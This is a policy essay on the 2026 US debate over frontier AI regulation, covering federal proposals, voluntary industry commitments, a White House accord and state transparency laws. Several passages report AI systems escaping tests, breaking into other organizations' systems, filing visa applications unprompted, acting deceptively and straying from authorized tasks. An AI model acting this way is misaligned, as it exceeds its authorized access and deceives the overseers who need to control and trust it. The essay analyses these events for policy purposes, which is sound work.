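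The argument from existing law works well for people who misuse AI, but less well for the break-ins of 2026. The main federal hacking statute punishes those who intentionally enter a computer without permission. When a model escapes a test through a configuration error, there may be no person who intended the intrusion. The victim can still sue for negligence, but first has to know about the intrusion, and two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. Cruz says Congress should fill gaps of this kind, so the argument is compatible with at least a narrow frontier statute.

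### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more general reason to doubt that AI needs drastic controls. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

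Their forecast depends on a distinction between several stages:

- Invention, when researchers develop better methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation, when companies turn those methods into products.
- Adoption, when a person or organization decides to use a product.
- Diffusion, when use spreads through the economy.

AI affects society in stages, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. If a model could read X-rays better than any radiologist, someone would still have to build a medical product around it, satisfy regulators and persuade hospitals to buy it, and the hospitals would then have to reorganize their work. Society therefore does not change as suddenly as models can improve, which leaves time to adapt.

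That reasoning doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because a criminal can use a new model the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They propose dealing with misuse through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier, which won't hold for long because rivals match the best models within months, and that money spent on defence still helps after that barrier fails.

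Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet and doing billions of dollars of damage, software companies fixed flaws faster, tested their products automatically and paid outsiders who reported weaknesses. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Some of the automatic testing tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, including "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, and they have become central to the work of defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker does. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

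Resilience is worth funding, but it is a poor substitute for some restrictions. It depends on work by many agencies and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the federal government is bad at organizing this. They also accept that limiting access to a new model might help for a short time. A few months' delay is most useful when defenders have a list of flaws to repair, so a brief restriction and a programme of repairs work better together. Resilience also does little about a developer that loses control of its own test. Hugging Face could have had stronger defences, but it would have been cheaper for OpenAI to contain its agents.

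### How its authors have answered 2026

The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview raised doubts about the theory in the spring. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the economic argument but not the reassurance about safety. Thompson argued that AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't expect, and that this justifies government in keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that language models extend decades of automated searching for software flaws, which society absorbed without giving government that power. They did not promise a smooth transition, and said that hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

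Some who favour light regulation have shifted their views further. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in *New Sages Unrivalled* that nobody could still credibly deny that language models matter to national security, and therefore to government.

The theory is most vulnerable to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that such a loop will start within two to ten years and produce models so capable that today's estimates of AI's limits become irrelevant. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the theory holds "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible one.

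The evidence from November is mixed on whether recursive self-improvement has arrived. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI is improving fast, and open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is wary of that estimate. Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence.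 METR itself attached substantial uncertainty to the figure.

The two results are compatible, since AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Still, a doubling of pace is awkward for a theory that depends on limits to how fast change can happen. Those limits are weakest inside an AI laboratory, where the people who invent a tool can start using it right away. So the theory remains a good guide to how fast hospitals or law firms will change, but it is less reliable for predicting how fast AI models will change.

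### The danger of state control

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear what government would do with the power to restrict models. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency or executive powers. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

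They expect such measures to expand. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license new models, restrict open weights and perhaps control who can use a model over the internet. It might then restrict what researchers can publish or whether they can move abroad. Each cheaper training method would weaken the controls and create pressure for tighter ones.

The history of encryption supports the case for few or no new rules. In the 1990s the federal government restricted exports of strong encryption software, proposed that it include a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials were right to worry that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages. But court rulings and executive decisions later undid most of the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping,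 and everyone's data would be easier to steal if the government had won.

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying case of government control, but it happened without any frontier AI statute, which suggests that the absence of a statute does not prevent such control. A well-drafted statute could restrain officials by listing the only grounds on which they may block a model, setting a time limit and giving the developer a quick appeal to a court. It would also give a hostile administration another way to punish developers. That is a serious objection to requiring prior approval, since officials can punish a company just by being slow, but a weak objection to requiring developers to publish their test results. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support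 transparency requirements and audits.

### Competition with China

Cruz's main argument is about competition with China. A Chinese victory could lead to a world order "built on surveillance and coercion", he said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Advanced AI brings military and economic power, and the American lead is short. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and Narayanan and Kapoor put such models only months behind the best closed ones. Even a modest delay from new rules could therefore matter.

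How much a rule would shrink the American lead over China depends on what it delays. Suppose the lead is six months and each new generation of models takes six months to build. If the government reviews every model for three months before its public release, the lead in released products falls to three months. It stays there, because the developer can build the next model during the review. But if the developer also may not use the new model in its own research during the review, and cannot make progress without it, each generation takes nine months. The lead then disappears after two generations if Chinese developers keep their pace. A duty to publish a safety plan would cause neither delay. The China argument is therefore strongest against rules that slow research itself, although Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down somewhat too.

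China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. They must also exclude content the state prohibits, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated material. These rules serve political control more than protection against catastrophe, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. Even so, Chinese chatbots need something close to prior approval, and their developers have stayed within months of the frontier, so regulation before release evidently does not have to ruin an AI industry.

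Some rules would even help the United States compete. Kraus mentions a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, that would make it harder to smuggle advanced chips to China by requiring the chips to report their location. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reverses Cruz's argument: the United States should extend its lead partly to gain time to manage the risks. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests in the podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that the country that uses AI most widely may win. If so, rules that make an anxious public more willing to use AI could be an advantage.

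### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 as a first step towards lighter regulation. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a product under relaxed rules and official supervision. Under the bill, a company that develops or uses AI could request a waiver from a particular federal regulation. It would have to describe the foreseeable risks and show that the benefits outweigh them, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*.

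The agency responsible for the regulation would have 90 days to decide on a waiver, with a possible 30-day extension. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose decision would be final. A waiver would last up to two years, and the office could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Normalisation and Diffusion by Oversight and Experimentation Act*, the company would have to report any incident that harmed health, safety or consumers within 72 hours. The office would also send Congress a yearly list of regulations to repeal or amend, and both chambers could adopt its proposals by simple majority, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate.

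The bill would not let anyone waive a federal statute or a state law, and consumers would keep their right to sue. Critics worry mainly about the White House's role. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* reports their concern that tight deadlines and the power to overrule agencies could turn a trial scheme into plain deregulation. Sandboxes need not mean deregulation, since the EU's AI Act, a much stricter law, requires every member state to set one up.

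The bill would change little for frontier safety now, because there are hardly any federal frontier safety rules to waive. It would matter more for lending, drones and self-driving cars. If Congress passed a frontier law, the bill could matter more for safety too. According to Kraus, it covers almost any agency regulation, including those that Congress has ordered an agency to write, so the White House might be able to excuse a developer from the detailed rules agencies write under the new law.

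The SANDBOX Act has not left Cruz's own committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists no action on it since its introduction. The committee has instead approved bills to protect children, including one on AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. If the SANDBOX Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Cruz will have to reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control.

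## Can voluntary promises and White House agreements be enough?

Because no federal statute is in force, the government relies mostly on voluntary commitments from frontier developers. A company may write its own safety policy, give government testers access to its models, or sign a pledge arranged by a president. Supporters think such promises can keep up with the technology better than a statute could. The main doubt is whether companies will keep their promises when doing so costs a lot of money.

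### Company frameworks and government testing

A safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with dangerous abilities in its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR counted twelve companies with one by the end of 2025. Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. The company names an ability that would worry it, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, or the testers can't rule it out, the company must add protections before release, such as tighter security for the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. Some frameworks have also included a promise to stop training if the protections are not ready.

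The company chooses the danger level, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can also rewrite the plan, although SB 53 requires large developers to follow whatever version they have published.

CAISI's testing agreements let the government test companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements giving it access to several leading developers' models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that a company's own staff usually lack. But CAISI cannot block a launch, whatever its testers find.

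### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump began his second term by promising to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, largely because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. A draft order called on developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Officials and companies worried about the effect on innovation, and Trump postponed the signing ceremony. Less than two weeks later, he signed a milder version, O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

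The final text is Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a scheme that works as follows:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
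2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is optional for developers. Thirty days is a maximum, so access for a single afternoon would also fit the wording. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The scheme also covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

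The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't treat the section as a licensing law, but they keep their powers under other statutes. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, on June 12, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

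The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The left-leaning think tank also objects that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two episodes are not enough to show that every developer now needs permission, and outsiders cannot check a secret framework. But OpenAI decided just after seeing what had happened to a competitor, so its cooperation is poor evidence that companies will make sacrifices without pressure. The arrangement also lets officials favour or punish a company without publishing a standard or giving reasons, which is what opponents of state control fear most.

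### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord, which Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026, is broader than the June order. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

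The two-page document sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
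- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already manage their finances in much this way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee. But listed companies must by law publish audited accounts, and auditors check them against common standards. Frontier AI has no agreed audit standard, though the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop one. For now, a company could write undemanding controls and still pass an audit of whether they work.

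The Accord carries no legal penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to its text, though, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

### What has happened since September

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. They also planned a reporting system to give the government early warning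 of breaches and hacks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules.

The Accord itself contained no dates. On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

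| Part of the Accord | Agreed step |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a timetable by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by January 31, 2027 |

These promises are better than the September ones because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so nobody could yet say whether the companies were complying. The promises set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies could also hire them a month before the minimum standards exist, and the board meetings are only an aim.

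In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" and wrote about a "giant loophole" in the Accord. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments. But the question is fair, since the Accord leaves each company to choose and pay its own auditor.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Companies' earlier promises to the White House give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. These promises remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

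Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence the company had met.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord, were among those 11.

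A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, so the scores don't show that the companies broke nearly half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some signatories largely do not build models. High scores don't show that the promises changed what companies did, since a company may have been doing the same things before it promised anything. The study's firmest finding is that two years after the promises, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept them, because the White House had set up no way to check.

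Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. The Accord does somewhat better than the 2023 promises on these points. It specifies people and bodies that each company must put in place, and nearly all its signatories are leading model developers. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

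The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict AI rules, publishes a broader scorecard. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades reflect the panel's view of good practice, not whether companies kept their promises, but they do show how much practice varies when each company sets its own standard.

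### When a promise becomes expensive

A company deciding whether to break a safety promise will weigh the cost of keeping it against the cost of breaking it. Suppose each month of delay to a new model costs the company $1 billion in lost sales, and breaking a public promise would cost it $1.5 billion through lost customers, resignations and angry officials. The company will then accept a delay of up to six weeks. If making the model safe would take six months, it does better financially to break the promise. On this reasoning, voluntary commitments work only for problems that a company can fix quickly, and the problems that take longest to fix may well be the most dangerous.

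Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. Its 2023 framework included a promise to pause training if its models' abilities advanced beyond its safety measures. Nobody knew how long a pause might last, so the possible cost had no limit. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. A company that had built its reputation on safety thus withdrew a promise because of the same competitive pressure that supporters of binding rules describe.

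Anthropic's reasoning may still be sound, since the world might be no safer if it stopped and less careful companies continued. It also changed the policy openly, and the decision hurt its reputation. The Next Web reported that a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety cited the change when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders can't test.

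OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, however, suggests that companies can restrain themselves voluntarily. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September, though no federal regulator had ordered it to. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, relayed by Reuters, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Commercial pressure alone would not explain why OpenAI gave up a finished product in a close race.

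However, the circumstances made caution easier than usual. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and a second public failure could have been ruinous. SB 53 was already in force, so OpenAI could have broken California law by releasing a model in breach of its published framework. The delay was also short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI has shown that it will give up about a month of sales when its reputation is at stake, but nobody knows whether it would give up a year of sales.

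### Do promises adapt faster than law?

Companies can make promises faster than Congress can pass laws. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about the Accord at a state dinner and that the companies signed it the following week. The Accord already covered models that break into other systems, a problem most people had first heard of that summer. Within about two months of promising to do so, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's.

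Amodei thinks good practice also spreads without government, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since the best researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from it, and Amodei concedes that commercial competition also pushes standards down. He also admits that a company has the most influence on others when it leads the field, and that leading the field speeds up the race.

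Signing quickly also doesn't mean acting quickly. The companies gave themselves until January 31, four months after they signed the Accord, to put minimum standards in place. METR estimates that AI time horizons double in less time than that. Concerns about speed, like concerns about lock-in, are also much stronger arguments against detailed technical rules than against a simple duty to report break-ins.

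Voluntary commitments also bind only those who make them. Microsoft and Amazon can ignore the Accord, and so can any start-up that reaches the frontier next year. The signatories cannot easily solve this by agreeing to slow down, because rivals who jointly delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict supply together.

Existing law gives some public promises legal force. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims, so it could act against a company that falsely said it had hired an independent auditor. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's vice chairs. But a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February, is not deceiving anyone, and neither the commission nor the task force can make it renew the promise.

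## What do the state laws in California, New York and Illinois require?

State law makes some of these promises legally binding. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have set one, but the governor vetoed it.

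### The bill California rejected

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote that bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the weights against theft and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, and it required yearly outside audits. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation.

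Supporters said that the leading companies had already promised to run such tests, so the bill would mostly make them keep that promise. Opponents answered that nobody knew how to measure an "unreasonable" risk, and that fear of lawsuits would keep useful models off the market. Developers of open-weight models also objected to being responsible for models that others had modified. If an outsider spent less than $10 million modifying a published model, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the result was safe.

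Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on more evidence, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

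The objection about use makes sense for harms such as biased lending, which depend on what a customer does with a model. It makes less sense for catastrophic risk, because a thief who steals a model that can help build a weapon won't limit it to basic functions. As for size, Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later with the same 10^26 threshold, though the new law required much less of the companies above it.

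### From safety standards to transparency

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the report's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Steptoe notes that the final law left out the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the law.

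New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments, which became law in March 2026. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's wording and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. As in California, legislators had voted for a safety standard, but the governor accepted only transparency rules.

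Illinois used the same template for SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and added a yearly outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). He said Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported.

### What the three laws require

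All three laws cover the same companies, because New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds for frontier developers and for large ones.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what protections it adds if so, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them.

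The table shows the main differences, based on the texts from AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
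| Extra publication | None | None | Audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
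| Whistleblower protection in the act | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None | Same group as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

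New York's law gives officials more authority than California's does. A large developer must register before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, name its main owners and pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can also write rules, without new legislation, that require further reports, such as more information after an incident. Illinois has a similar registration scheme, and auditors there will check whether a developer obeyed the law, including by following its own safety plan.

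### How publishing a plan could make a model safer

Transparency rules are supposed to work in two ways. Publication lets researchers, customers and journalists compare companies' precautions and criticise the weak ones. It also lets prosecutors hold companies to what they publish. A company that promises to test whether every model could help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, has broken the law even if nobody gets hurt.

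SB 53 is also meant to inform later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that government can check. Legislators can then write stricter rules with better information. But officials have little means of checking that evidence, because SB 53 requires no audit and gives no agency a right to inspect a developer's systems. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

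The bigger weakness is that each company sets its own standard. Suppose a developer's plan defines a model as dangerous only if it can design, make and release a new virus without human help. The plan covers every topic on the state's list, and the developer runs the test it describes. The developer's next model cannot do laboratory work, but it can guide a beginner through most of the steps. The developer can release that model, truthfully report that it stayed below the danger level, and still comply with the law.

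Suppose a rival promises to hold back any model that gives a beginner real help, then releases a model two weeks before finishing the promised checks. Only the rival faces a penalty, even though its policy is safer. Lawyers would therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible.

Because the plans are public, the prospect of criticism gives developers some reason not to write weak ones, though perhaps not much. SB 53 allowed Anthropic to drop its pause commitments in February 2026, because a developer may weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small. If a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion in sales, a $1 million fine equals about 43 minutes of lost sales. By comparison, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $14 million for a harmful violation involving a model that cost $140 million to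 train.

### Which incidents companies must report

Incident reports should help officials notice patterns that no single company can see. If three developers each report that a model escaped through the same faulty test environment, the state can warn a fourth. For that to work, companies have to report near misses as well as disasters, as airlines do.

The state laws leave out most near misses. All three define a critical safety incident as one of the following:

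- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

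OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under the first three categories, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the fourth applies is arguable. The agents got around their restrictions during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI. A shorter reporting deadline makes no difference if an event falls outside the definition. The federal FRONTIER Act would borrow much of this list, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no injury requirement for loss of control.

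Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could describe near misses, including attempts to get around oversight, but they are confidential and the company decides how much detail to include. The public transparency reports don't make up for this, because a developer must publish one only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models.

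### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken its safety plan. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from those terms.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the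 disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes members of the safety team, but probably not an engineer on another team who comes across alarming test results. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility this way. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but it is less help if the company is doing something dangerous that its own weak plan allows.

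Under the new provisions, an employee can win a court order and legal fees but no damages, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), although SB 53 preserves the employee's claims under other laws.

New York's act contains no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law therefore covers more people than the special provisions in California and Illinois.

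### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Critics of disclosure laws argue that a state may not force a company to publish its views on a disputed subject, such as how dangerous AI might become. In a December 2025 order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate the Constitution.

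Courts are strict about most laws that compel speech, but a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, gives states more leeway to require commercial disclosures. A state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Defenders of the frontier laws say that safety reports belong in this category, along with warning labels and financial statements.

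Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California make that defence less certain. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The companies would have given those assessments to the state privately, so keeping a report confidential does not remove the problem.

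Defenders reply that both laws forced companies to express opinions about lawful speech, while SB 53 mostly concerns a product's security and capabilities. This argument is strongest for incident reports, since the date on which a model broke into a server is a fact. It is weaker for a safety plan, which must explain when the company considers a model dangerous. Even there, the company chooses its own definition, and the state doesn't require it to agree that catastrophe is likely. Leaving the definition to companies makes the law weaker as a safety standard but easier to defend in court. The compelled-speech objection would be harder to answer if California prescribed the danger levels and made companies describe their models in those terms.

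### The first year in California

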